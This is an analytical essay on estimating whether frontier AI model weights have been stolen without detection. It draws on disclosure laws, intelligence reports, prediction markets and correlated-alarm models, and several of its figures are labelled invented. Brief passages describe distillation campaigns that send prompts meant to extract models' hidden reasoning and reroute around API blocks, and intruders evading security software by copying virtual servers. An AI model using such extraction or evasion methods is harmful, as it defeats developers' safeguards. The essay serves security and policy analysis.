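A state gives up some of this secrecy if it wants its companies to benefit, because it has to share the weights with engineers outside its security services, and each additional person might talk or leave a trace. A company might also give the theft away by releasing a product that resembles the original too closely.

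### Defectors, foreign spies and researchers

People other than the thief can also expose a theft. As an invented example, suppose 200 people in a spy service know about a stolen copy for three years, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of defecting and revealing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 6%. But a defector would more likely tell another government than a newspaper, and if that government publicized only one in three such cases, the public's chance of hearing about the theft would be about 2%. A foreign intelligence service that intercepts the thief's messages would often stay quiet too, to protect its source. Governments do sometimes speak out. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies that had been training on the answers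 of American models. The three US agencies published this advisory in September 2026, nearly two years after the earliest activity it describes.

Researchers might also recognise a stolen model, and they have become better at it. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) explains a test of a model's ancestry that Potts and his colleagues published in 2025. A language model is trained on texts in a particular order, and later texts affect it more strongly than earlier ones. A developer that suspects another model of being a copy can check whether that model assigns higher probabilities to texts that came later in the training of the developer's own model. An unrelated model's probabilities should not follow that order, so a match is strong evidence that the suspect model descends from the developer's.

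The test needs only part of the training order, and it still works if somebody has trained the copy further or blended it with other models. But the developer also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns, or at least some text it has written, and can get neither from a copy on a spy service's private servers. A developer could test every public model, find no match, and learn nothing about private copies. Good ancestry tests might even lower r, if they deter thieves from releasing stolen models.

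### How much an observation can change the odds

Some people think that if a state had stolen weights, the theft would have shown by now in the behaviour of that state's companies or the quality of their models. Most of this discussion is about China. The absence of such signs lowers the odds of a theft if it is likelier without a theft than with one. As with silence, the new odds are the old odds divided by the ratio of those two probabilities.

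The worked example assumes a 10% chance that a state took the weights, or odds of 1 to 9. The table shows how different likelihood ratios change that chance.

| How much likelier the observation is without a theft | Probability of a theft by a state afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 9.6% |
| 1.1 times | 9.2% |
| 1.5 times | 6.9% |
| 2 times | 5.3% |
| 10 times | 1.1% |

A ratio close to 1 hardly changes the probability.

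### The judgement on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and claimed to have spent very little on training it. Many Americans wondered whether it had stolen something. University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not determine whether DeepSeek had stolen model weights, but considered it unlikely because of "the lack of secondary indicators". It added that a theft is "likely to be noticed only by the victim".

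These two statements are in tension. If the developer is the only one who would notice a theft, university researchers should expect to see no sign of one whether or not it happened, so the lack of signs is weak evidence that there was no theft. It would be stronger evidence if the developer could be relied on to notice a theft and announce it.

The researchers may have had other signs in mind. To tell whether a company is using chips that the US has banned it from buying, they recommend looking at its power consumption, materials and staffing. Those signs could reveal a large hidden data centre used for training a model. They would be much less useful for finding stolen weights, because the expensive training is already done and a small team could run the copy on a few servers.

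The judgement is more convincing about DeepSeek itself. The researchers thought that the company had probably trained on a strong American model's answers, which would explain much of its success without theft of weights. DeepSeek also published its model, so American developers could compare it with their own. This makes it less likely that DeepSeek released a disguised copy, but doesn't help much in judging whether a Chinese spy service had a copy and kept it to itself.

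As an invented example, suppose the researchers had a 99% chance of seeing no secondary signs if no state had stolen any weights, and a 90% chance if one had. The ratio of these chances is 1.1, so seeing no signs lowers the probability of a theft by a state from 10% to 9.2%. To halve the odds, the researchers would have needed at least a 50% chance of spotting signs if a theft had happened, which is hard to reconcile with their view that probably only the victim would notice.

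### The argument from mass querying

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI seems to offer better evidence that China has no stolen weights. According to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They bought access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations" and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked them. The agencies concluded that copying the models this way was the core of the companies' development strategy.

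A company with a stolen copy would need none of this. It could run the model on its own machines and collect as many answers as its chips allowed, and nobody could block it.

OpenAI's complaint about Moonshot is a clearer example. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that in July 2026 thousands of users sent OpenAI's models prompts designed to make them reveal their hidden reasoning, the working a model writes out before it answers. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw up to 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. It believed that a core group of these users was associated with Moonshot, and said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems. Anyone who held the weights could read the hidden reasoning by running the model, so Moonshot very probably did not have the weights in July.

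Suppose, using invented figures, that a Chinese company had an 80% chance of running such a campaign if it had no stolen copy and a 20% chance if it had one. The campaign would then be four times as likely without a stolen copy, and seeing it would lower an observer's estimate that Moonshot held the weights from 2% to about 0.5%. A company with a copy might still send queries because it has few chips of its own and the American developer's machines do the computing, or because the queries go to a newer model than the one it holds.

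But these are companies, and the most likely thief in China is a spy service. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, attributed copying through queries to companies. He expected China's most extreme methods to involve substantial support from the Communist Party's national security agencies. A spy service could have the weights while six companies, unaware of the theft, kept sending queries.

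The argument therefore depends on whether the spy service would share. If it would give the weights to the companies 10% of the time, the chance of mass querying after a theft is:

(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74

If there was no theft, the chance of seeing no evidence of one is 0.8. That is about 1.08 times the chance if a state did steal the weights, so the absence of evidence lowers the probability of a theft by a state from 10% to 9.3%. If the service would share what it knew half the time, the ratio would be 1.6 and the probability would fall from 10% to 6.5%.

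There are reasons to favor the higher figure. China's government wants its companies to do well in AI, and a stolen model would help them more than it would help a few analysts. The agencies also believe that the government probably knew about the querying, which suggests some contact between it and the companies. But most of these companies publish their best models, and an intelligence service that gave the weights to several competitors would have little control over what they released. The government could also have known about the queries without taking part in them. A figure nearer 10% than 50% seems reasonable, but nobody outside the Chinese government can check it.

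The campaigns could also suggest that the companies send queries because China is unable to steal the weights. Mahmood doubts that China lacks this ability. According to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, he said at the hearing that the United States was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the CCP decided to steal them. This is one witness's opinion, and it doesn't show whether the CCP has decided to.

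### The argument from the capability gap

Another argument is that if somebody in China had the weights of a leading American model, we might expect the gap between Chinese and American models to disappear. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast on AI, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

The chance that the thief would give itself away depends on how it used the weights. Suppose an American company releases a model in January that Chinese developers would normally match in mid-July. If a Chinese company released a disguised copy in March, the gap would drop to two months, and the copy would stay ahead of China's own models for another four and a half months. People who track test scores would notice the jump and want to know where it came from.

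If a Chinese company instead trained its own models on answers from a stolen copy it kept private, the gap would narrow gradually. That would look very much like the effect of mass querying, because only the source of the answers differs.

If a spy service used the copy for hacking or analysis, the gap wouldn't change, because the service would have no reason to enter its models in public tests.

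The size of the gap can be explained without theft. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that China's shortage of computing power should put its models about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half of that gap, which would leave about six and a half months, matching the actual gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, a US official says distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

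The fact that the estimates add up neatly doesn't show that there was no theft. They are rough, and an error of a month or two could hide the contribution of a stolen model. The estimate for distillation might even include that contribution, if some of the answers that Chinese developers trained on came from a stolen copy.

Individual models can offer better evidence. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its most powerful model, Kimi K3, is behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A disguised copy of one of those models should perform about as well as the original on most tasks, so these mixed results are a reason to think K3 isn't a copy. The scores are Moonshot's own, but the company has published the model's weights, so anyone can repeat the tests.

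Suppose there was a 95% chance of seeing a gap of several months if no theft had happened. Suppose also that there was a 10% chance that a state that had stolen the weights would let a company release a copy, which would close the gap, and that otherwise the chance of seeing the gap was unchanged. The chance of seeing the gap after a theft is then 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The ratio of 95% to 85.5% is 1.11, so the probability of a theft by a state falls from 10% to 9.1%.

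Multiplying the ratios for the missing signs, the mass querying and the gap gives 1.32, which would lower the probability of theft to 7.8%. Even this reduction is too large, because the three observations largely repeat the same evidence. A theft would affect each of them mainly if the state had passed the weights to companies. Someone who is sure that the state would keep the weights to itself should barely change their estimate after seeing all three.

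### The example's values for r

The table gives r for each kind of thief in the worked example. Every number is invented.

| Kind of thief | Purpose | Share of thefts | Chance of exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Extort the developer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.400 |
| | Publish the weights | 0.3 | 1 | 0.300 |
| | Sell them | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 |
| | Use them privately | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
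| | **Total, r** | | | **0.8** |
| Insiders and rival firms | Publish the weights | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| | Offer the model to customers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| | Use them privately | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.048 |
| | **Total, r (rounded)** | | | **0.2** |
| States | Use them privately | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.027 |
| | Let a company release a copy | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| | **Total, r (rounded)** | | | **0.05** |

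With these values, the lack of any outside sign cuts the odds of a theft by criminals by 80%, but the odds of a theft by a state by only 5%. A careless criminal who took the weights would very probably have been in the news.

The figure for criminals depends on how many sell the weights secretly. If half sold to governments and only one in ten of those sales became known, and the other half behaved as in the table, r would be 0.45. The figure for insiders and rivals would be much higher if most of these thieves were employees who wanted to publish the weights, and lower if most were large companies with good lawyers.

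For states, the 3% chance that private use comes to light is slightly above the 2% from the defector calculation, to allow for interceptions and mistakes. The 25% chance for a released copy is low because the company could disguise it with further training, and because distillation could also explain a resemblance. Suspicion alone doesn't count as exposure, so an unexplained jump in test scores would raise the odds of a theft but isn't included in r. Someone who gives more weight to the behaviour of Chinese companies and the capability gap could set r for states at 0.1 instead, which has the same effect as a ratio of 1.11. Applying the ratios as well would count the same evidence twice.

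## Estimating the chance that a discovered theft would be made public

A developer that discovers a theft may not tell anyone outside the company. The announcement rate a is the chance that a discovered theft has become public by now, whether through the company's own statement, a leak, a court case or a government. The lower this rate is, the weaker the lack of public reports is as evidence against a theft, compared with the developer's own lack of findings.

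### How much less the public sees

Suppose 1,000 thefts occur and the developer notices 30% of them (d). Half of those it notices become public (a), and the thief's conduct or a third party exposes 10% of all the thefts not made public that way (r). All three percentages are invented. The developer notices 300 thefts and learns of 70 of the other 700 from outside, so it knows of 370. The public learns of 235 thefts, including 150 that the developer noticed and 85 of the remaining 850.

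The same count in letters is:

developer's visibility = 1 − (1−d)(1−r) = 37%

public's visibility = 1 − (1−d·a)(1−r) = 23.5%

Each formula is 100% minus the chance that every route fails. If the starting probability of a theft is 20%, the absence of evidence lowers it to 13.6% for the developer and 16.1% for the public.

The public's 16.1% includes both thefts that developers are hiding and thefts they haven't detected. Suppose thieves took the weights of 200 developers out of 1,000. The developers would know of 74 of these thefts and the public would know of 47. Of the 953 developers with no public sign of a theft, 27 would be keeping one secret and 126 would have lost their weights without knowing it. With these numbers, an outsider should worry much more about undetected thefts than about hidden ones.

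Both formulas assume that whether the developer notices a theft is independent of whether outsiders expose it, but a careless thief makes both more likely. Suppose d is 60% and r is 20% for the half of thieves who are careless, and both are zero for the other half. The averages are still 30% and 10%, but the developer's visibility falls to 34% and the public's to 22%. Estimating the chances separately for each kind of thief, as the worked example does, removes some of this error. The developer's figure is also slightly too low because the developer may get private tips and ransom demands that never reach the public.

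A company can't announce a theft it hasn't discovered, so the announcement rate matters less when the notice rate is low. If a developer notices 5% of thefts by states and keeps a promise to announce every theft it notices, the absence of an announcement cuts the public's odds of a state theft by only 5%. If it notices half of thefts by criminals, the absence of an announcement under the same promise halves the odds of a theft by criminals.

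### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

A company that sells access to its models has reasons to hide a theft. Customers might doubt that their data was safe, and investors might pay less for a company whose main asset had been copied. OpenAI and Anthropic have readily accused Chinese companies of distillation, but distillation reflects badly mainly on the company doing it. A theft of weights would also expose the developer's security failure.

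The Fireworks breaches became public partly because they affected other companies. Fireworks had to deal with its customers, and one of them, Notion, published its own notice. A thief who took only a developer's own weights might not touch any customer's data, in which case there would be no affected customers to inform or to make the theft public.

Investigators may also ask a company to delay its announcement, since an intruder who doesn't know that anyone has noticed may lead them to others. The network equipment maker F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that state hackers had got into its systems. The US Justice Department decided in September that a delay was warranted, and F5 made the theft public on 15 October, 67 days after learning of the intrusion. Such requests usually only postpone an announcement, so they lower the chance that a discovered theft is already public more for a recent theft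 than for an old one.

Secrets that come from intelligence agencies can last much longer. If an agency learned of a theft from an informant and told the developer in confidence, the developer might not be free to repeat it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) ended its November report on Chinese AI models with a classified annex. The annex shows that the government's public account of the subject is incomplete, but it isn't a sign that anyone stole weights, because Congress could classify many other things about Chinese AI companies.

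Companies may also be unsure what a thief took. According to Claims Journal, a source told Bloomberg that the second Fireworks breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Reviewing that many files takes time. A developer that sees a large unexplained transfer may never find out whether it contained weights, and a lawyer could reasonably advise against announcing a theft that might not have happened.

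Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer confirms 60% of the thefts it notices and only suspects the other 40%. If 75% of the confirmed thefts and 10% of the suspected ones become public, a is 49%. Better logs would raise a as well as d, because the developer could confirm more of its suspicions.

Employees can reveal a theft that their company doesn't disclose. But *AI Emergency Preparedness* quotes a 2024 appeal by former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind, who wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also wrote that AI companies had only weak obligations to share information about risks with governments, "and none with civil society".

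### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the board, and told the staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The public found out in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it.

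According to the newspaper, the executives decided against an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and so not a threat to national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote to the board after the breach that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

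The executives' first reason would also apply to a theft of weights, since weights contain no customer records as such. Their second would apply if the thief were an ordinary criminal. But losing a whole model is far more serious than losing some forum posts, so a company that kept quiet about the posts might well announce the theft of a model.

The case also gives a rough idea of how well employees keep a secret. If we assume that 400 people heard about the intrusion in April 2023 and that the news had an even chance of staying out of the press for 15 months, each person had about a 0.14% chance per year of revealing it. At that rate, if 50 people knew of a stolen model, the chance that at least one would reveal it within three years would be only 19%. People might feel a stronger duty to speak about a stolen model, so the real chance could be much higher.

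Nobody can calculate a, the chance that a discovered theft would be made public, by counting known cases, because the count leaves out discovered thefts that stayed secret.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules could force a developer to report a theft. They differ in what triggers a report and who receives it.

| Rule | Trigger | Does suspicion count? | Deadline | Recipient | What the public gets |
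|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | No, the deadline runs from discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Yes, if the developer reasonably believes that both the theft and the injury happened | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
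| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | 5 days | The EU's AI Office | Nothing automatically |
| US securities rule | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Partly, since the company must know of an intrusion but not everything taken | 4 business days after the company judges it material | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The filing itself |

Both state laws apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. The Californian law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy service could copy the best American model and run it privately for years without the developer having to report the theft. Even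 if the copy helped to injure someone, the developer would need to connect the injury to the theft.

A report under SB 53 is also exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, so the law informs the government more than the public. From 2027 the state will publish combined figures without names, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security. A total of zero would rule out only reported thefts that led to an injury.

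SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that knew of a theft would therefore take a legal risk by claiming that its weights were secure, but it could still say nothing. So a clear denial is slightly better evidence than silence that no theft occurred.

New York enacted a broader rule in 2025 and then narrowed it. An earlier text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if it was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". When the bill passed the senate in June 2025, its sponsor announced in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that companies would have to disclose the theft of a dangerous model. The New York State Senate's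 *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the increased-risk test with California's requirement of death or injury. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a research group, contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and "reasonable belief" standard with California's 15-day deadline. The shorter deadline helps only after a theft has hurt someone, and reports in New York are also confidential. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. These sums are small compared with the value of a leading model.

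The EU code has the broadest reporting trigger because it doesn't require anybody to be hurt. According to the law firm BCLP, it asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. A theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly qualify. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, says the code's rule for disruptions of critical infrastructure also applies when a developer reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. If the same standard applies to breaches, a developer would have to report a suspected theft. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, says developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

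The code is voluntary but helps developers comply with binding EU law, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Meta declined to sign. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the Commission's approach to data breaches. The Commission's position makes it less risky for a developer to report privately, but it gives the public no right to see the report.

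Only the securities rule requires the company to tell the public. Since December 2023, companies listed in the US have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety, in stages totaling up to 120 days. F5 delayed its disclosure under this provision.

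The rule covers Alphabet and Meta, and would cover Anthropic once it has sold shares to the public. Its effect depends on what each company judges to be material. Anthropic would struggle to argue that investors don't care about the theft of its best model. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it could argue that one stolen model hardly changes its value. A company that suspects a theft but can't confirm any intrusion doesn't have to disclose anything yet.

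Apart from the EU code, these rules would probably not have made the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI public any sooner, because nobody was hurt, the hacker took no weights, and OpenAI was a private company.

### Questions from Congress

On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They asked what each company would tell the US government if it "detects, suspects, or reasonably assesses" that someone linked to a foreign country had accessed or copied its weights. They asked any company without a policy for this to say so and explain why. The standard letter appears in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

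The senators' question goes much further than the state laws because it covers suspected thefts and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. They also asked how many people had privileged access to the weights and whether the company believed it could protect them against China, and they wanted written answers by 26 May. But a policy of telling the government would not make thefts more visible to the public, and an answer given in April or May is weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure in November.

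Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sent letters dated 30 September asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters). The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

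The companies did not have to answer either letter, and they could reply in private. A full and truthful reply would tell Khanna about any theft the company had discovered, even one it had not made public. In the example at the start of this section, learning that the company knew of no theft would lower his estimate from 16.1% to 13.6%.

A refusal would be weak evidence that a company was hiding a theft. Before the letter, 27 of the 953 silent developers in that example, or 2.8%, were hiding a theft they knew about. Suppose a company hiding a theft refuses to answer 90% of the time, and any other company refuses 60% of the time because its lawyers dislike such questions. (Both figures are invented.) A refusal would then raise the chance that the company was hiding a theft from 2.8% to 4.2%.

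### What prediction markets forecast

Some people look to prediction markets for the probability of a theft. The best known is Manifold's play-money market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models...*. It settles as "yes" if, by the end of 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack after the market opened and believes the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. In May 2026 the price implied a 41% chance.

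This is a forecast of an announcement. The market would settle as "no" if there had been no theft, but also if a spy service stole a model and nobody noticed, if the developer found the theft and kept it secret, or if a government revealed it and the developer never confirmed it. Someone who believes that a theft is 20% likely, that d is 30% and that a is 50% should put the chance of an announcement at only 3%, leaving aside thefts that the developer confirms after outsiders expose them.

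Inferring the probability of theft from a price requires estimates of d and a. With the same d and a, each theft has a 15% chance of leading to an announcement, so even if three independent thefts were certain, the chance of at least one announcement would be only 39%. A trader who thought 41% was right must have expected developers to notice and announce a far larger share of thefts. The price may also have been a poor estimate, since few people had traded. One trader who bet against an announcement put the chance at 18%, and another at about 25%.

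The second trader listed three hurdles: a successful attack, the theft of weights rather than something else, and an announcement by a company that had "every incentive to downplay" the theft. The other trader cited the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI as the precedent for how such disclosures happen. Both were partly betting that *a*, the chance that a discovered theft would be made public, is low, so their low estimates are only weak evidence that thefts are rare. If the market settles as "no" at the end of December, that will provide no evidence beyond the public silence an observer has already taken into account.

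### The example's announcement rate

The worked example sets a at 0.5 for all three kinds of thief. That value is invented, but it is close to the 49% from the calculation with confirmed and suspected thefts. The secrecy around the 2023 intrusion and the narrow state laws are reasons to use a lower value. The number of people who would have to keep quiet about a stolen model is a reason to use a higher one, as is the securities rule if the company is listed.

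Using a single value of *a* for all thefts is a simplification. The value is probably higher for thefts by criminals, because the developer has less reason to keep them secret and the thieves may talk. It is probably lower for thefts by states, because governments ask for secrecy. The error for states matters little, since the example assumes that developers notice only 5% of thefts by states.

Reasonable people could also disagree about the average, but the effect is limited. With d at 30%, r at 10% and a starting probability of 20%, silence lowers the public's estimate of the chance of theft to 17.2% if a is 0.25 and to 14.8% if a is 0.75.

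## Putting the estimates together

Every input in the worked example now has an invented value. The calculation below combines these values, first for the developer, who sees more, and then for the public. It sets the false alarm rate f to zero.

### The developer's result

Imagine again 1,000 developers like the one in the example. Criminals have stolen weights from 50 of them, insiders or rival firms from another 50, and states from another 100, for a total of 200. The developers notice some of these thefts, outside exposure reveals some of the rest, and the others stay hidden.

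| Kind of thief | Thefts | Missed by the developer | Still hidden after outside exposure | Visibility (v) | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 50 | 25 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| Insiders and rival firms | 50 | 25 | 20 | 0.60 | 2.2% |
| States | 100 | 95 | 90.25 | 0.0975 | 9.9% |
| Total | 200 | 145 | 115.25 | | 12.6% |

The visibility column is 1 − (1−d)(1−r). For criminals, this is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.90. The last column is the number of hidden thefts divided by the roughly 915 silent developers. Silence therefore lowers the probability of a theft from 20% to 12.6%.

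The absence of evidence nearly rules out theft by criminals. The developer's staff would have noticed half of such thefts, and most of the other thieves would have demanded money or published the weights, leaving only one in ten undiscovered. A state would probably have gone unnoticed and kept quiet, so the absence of evidence lowers the probability of theft by a state only from 10% to 9.9%.

States committed half of all the thefts but 78% of the hidden ones. Of the 85 thefts that developers know about, criminals committed 45, insiders and rivals 30, and states only 10. Someone who judged the danger from known cases would worry most about criminals, who are the least likely to have an undiscovered copy.

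Vets use a more elaborate version of this table to decide whether a region is free of a cattle disease that nobody has found there. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady et al., 2024) describes the standard method, called a scenario tree, which divides the animals into groups with different risks of infection, works out the chance that testing would have found the disease in each group, and combines the results. The method also sets the false alarm rate to zero, because vets investigate every positive test until they confirm it or rule it out. A developer can justify f = 0 in the same way if its staff follow up every alert about the weight files.

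### The public's result

For the public, the same formula applies with d halved, because the announcement rate a is 0.5.

| Kind of thief | Developer's visibility | Public's visibility | Developer's probability after silence | Public's probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Insiders and rival firms | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| States | 0.0975 | 0.074 | 9.9% | 10.0% |
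| Total | | | 12.6% | 14.0% |

The public's estimate of 14.0% is only slightly higher than the developer's 12.6%. Among the 1,000 developers, about 15 are keeping a theft secret, and in 10 of those cases the thief was an insider or a rival firm. Developers notice many thefts of this kind, and few become public unless the developer discloses them. If every developer announced every theft it noticed, the public's estimate would fall only to 12.6%.

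### Using one thief's visibility for all of them

A developer might measure how well it catches criminals, perhaps by hiring a team that uses their methods, and apply that rate to all thieves. If visibility were 0.90 for all 200 thefts, only 20 would stay hidden. The probability of theft given no evidence would then be 20 in 820, or 2.4%, about a fifth of the correct 12.6%.

A smaller version of the mistake is easier to make. The developer might correctly assume that a state would keep quiet but still use the criminals' notice rate of 0.5 for states, which gives 8.3%.

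This error is easy to make with published figures about intrusions because they usually mix different attackers. Mandiant's overall median dwell time, for example, combines criminals with spies. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommended measuring how well a system detects each category of attack separately. They found that the few published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only averages, and the one that separated attacks used only eight broad categories.

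Vets have the same problem when they test animals for disease. *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic*, which assesses the country's claim to have a negligible risk of scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, explains that some animals are more likely to be infected and that infection is easier to detect in some than in others. Testing only the animals in which infection is easy to detect would make the country look safer than the evidence justifies.

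Averaging the developer's visibility across the three kinds of thief doesn't solve the problem. Weighting each kind by its share of thefts gives an average of 42% and the correct total of 12.6%, but an observer who used that average would still think a hidden thief was as likely to be a criminal as before. The unweighted average is 53%, which gives 10.5% because it counts states as a third of the thefts instead of half.

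Even the correct average gives too low a probability of theft if the developer uses it again for a second set of checks. Suppose the second set is as good as the first and independent of it, and also finds nothing. Using the 42% average again would lower the probability of theft from 12.6% to 7.7%. Using a separate visibility for each kind of thief lowers it only to 10.1%, because most of the thieves who escaped the first set are states, which the second set would also usually miss.

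### Alarms that miss the same thief

The 10.1% estimate is still optimistic, because two sets of checks are rarely independent. A thief who can get past one can often get past the other for the same reason.

Suppose a developer has three alarms, one for strange logins, one for unusual reading of the weight files and one for large transfers, and each detects half of all thefts. If the alarms fail independently, all three miss 12.5% of thefts. If they all miss the same thefts, that figure is 50%. If the probability of a theft was 20% before considering the alarms, silence from all three lowers it to 3.0% in the first case and 11.1% in the second. A single silent alarm would also lower it to 11.1%, so in the second case the other two add no reassurance.

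Yoder and colleagues describe intruders who found a way to make several alarms fail together. Many companies run virtual servers, which are computers simulated in software, and manage them all from one central program. In at least two cases the intruders used this program to copy whole servers, including some that stored passwords. They never switched the copy on, so the security software installed on it never ran, and installing more security products on the server would not have helped. Then they deleted the copy, in one published example less than half an hour after making it. The management program did log the copying, so someone who read its records could have noticed.

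Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for two alarms, A and B:

chance that both miss = (chance that A misses × chance that B misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the thieves who tend to escape one alarm also tend to escape the other. For instance, suppose half of all thieves are clumsy, and each alarm misses 10% of them, while the other half are skilled, and each alarm misses 90% of them. Each alarm then misses 50% of thieves on average, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But both alarms miss 1% of the clumsy thieves and 81% of the skilled ones, or 41% of all thieves. The covariance is the difference, 16 percentage points. A third alarm of the same kind lowers the share of thieves who escape every alarm to 36.5%, and silence from all three lowers a 20% starting probability of theft to 8.4%.

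The covariance can also be negative. Suppose one alarm misses 10% of outside intruders and 90% of dishonest employees, and another does the reverse. If the two groups are equally common, each alarm misses half of all cases, but together they miss only 9%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a company choosing two detectors should not simply buy the two that perform best alone.

It is hard to know how far real alarms fail together. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini of systems that rely on several versions of the same program, reports that research has shown that failures can't be assumed to be independent, and that the real dependence is difficult to measure, though using several versions still helped. An observer who doesn't know the dependence can use a cautious limit, because for any one kind of thief, the share who escape every alarm can't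 be larger than the share who escape the best one. For the three alarms above, that limit is 50%.

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, shows how much this can matter. The plane had two recorders, each with an underwater beacon. Ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. In 2010 French accident investigators asked a team of analysts to calculate where the wreck probably lay. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) gives each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The ships therefore had a 92% chance of hearing at least one beacon if the beacons failed independently, but only 72% if a crash that destroyed one would destroy both. The team averaged the two figures, giving the second three times the weight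 of the first, and used 77%.

Both beacons had probably failed. The wreck lay in an area the ships had covered thoroughly, and a search team found it in April 2011 after a week of looking. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, Welsh (2014) pointed out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated that area as ruled out.

The analysts also capped every estimate of a sensor's chance of success at 90%, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be too high in earlier searches. They assigned a 70% chance that the first six days of air and sea searches had been ineffective for some unknown reason, since they found it hard to believe that an effective search would have found no debris.

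A failed search should therefore change our beliefs about both where the wreck is and whether the beacons worked. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) recommends calculating both together. The same calculation works for a developer's theft alarm. Suppose a theft is 20% likely, the alarm has an 80% chance of working, and a working alarm catches 90% of thefts. If the alarm stays silent, the probability of a theft falls to 6.5%, and the probability that the alarm was broken rises from 20% to 23%. If a theft happened despite the silence, there is a 71% chance that the alarm was broken.

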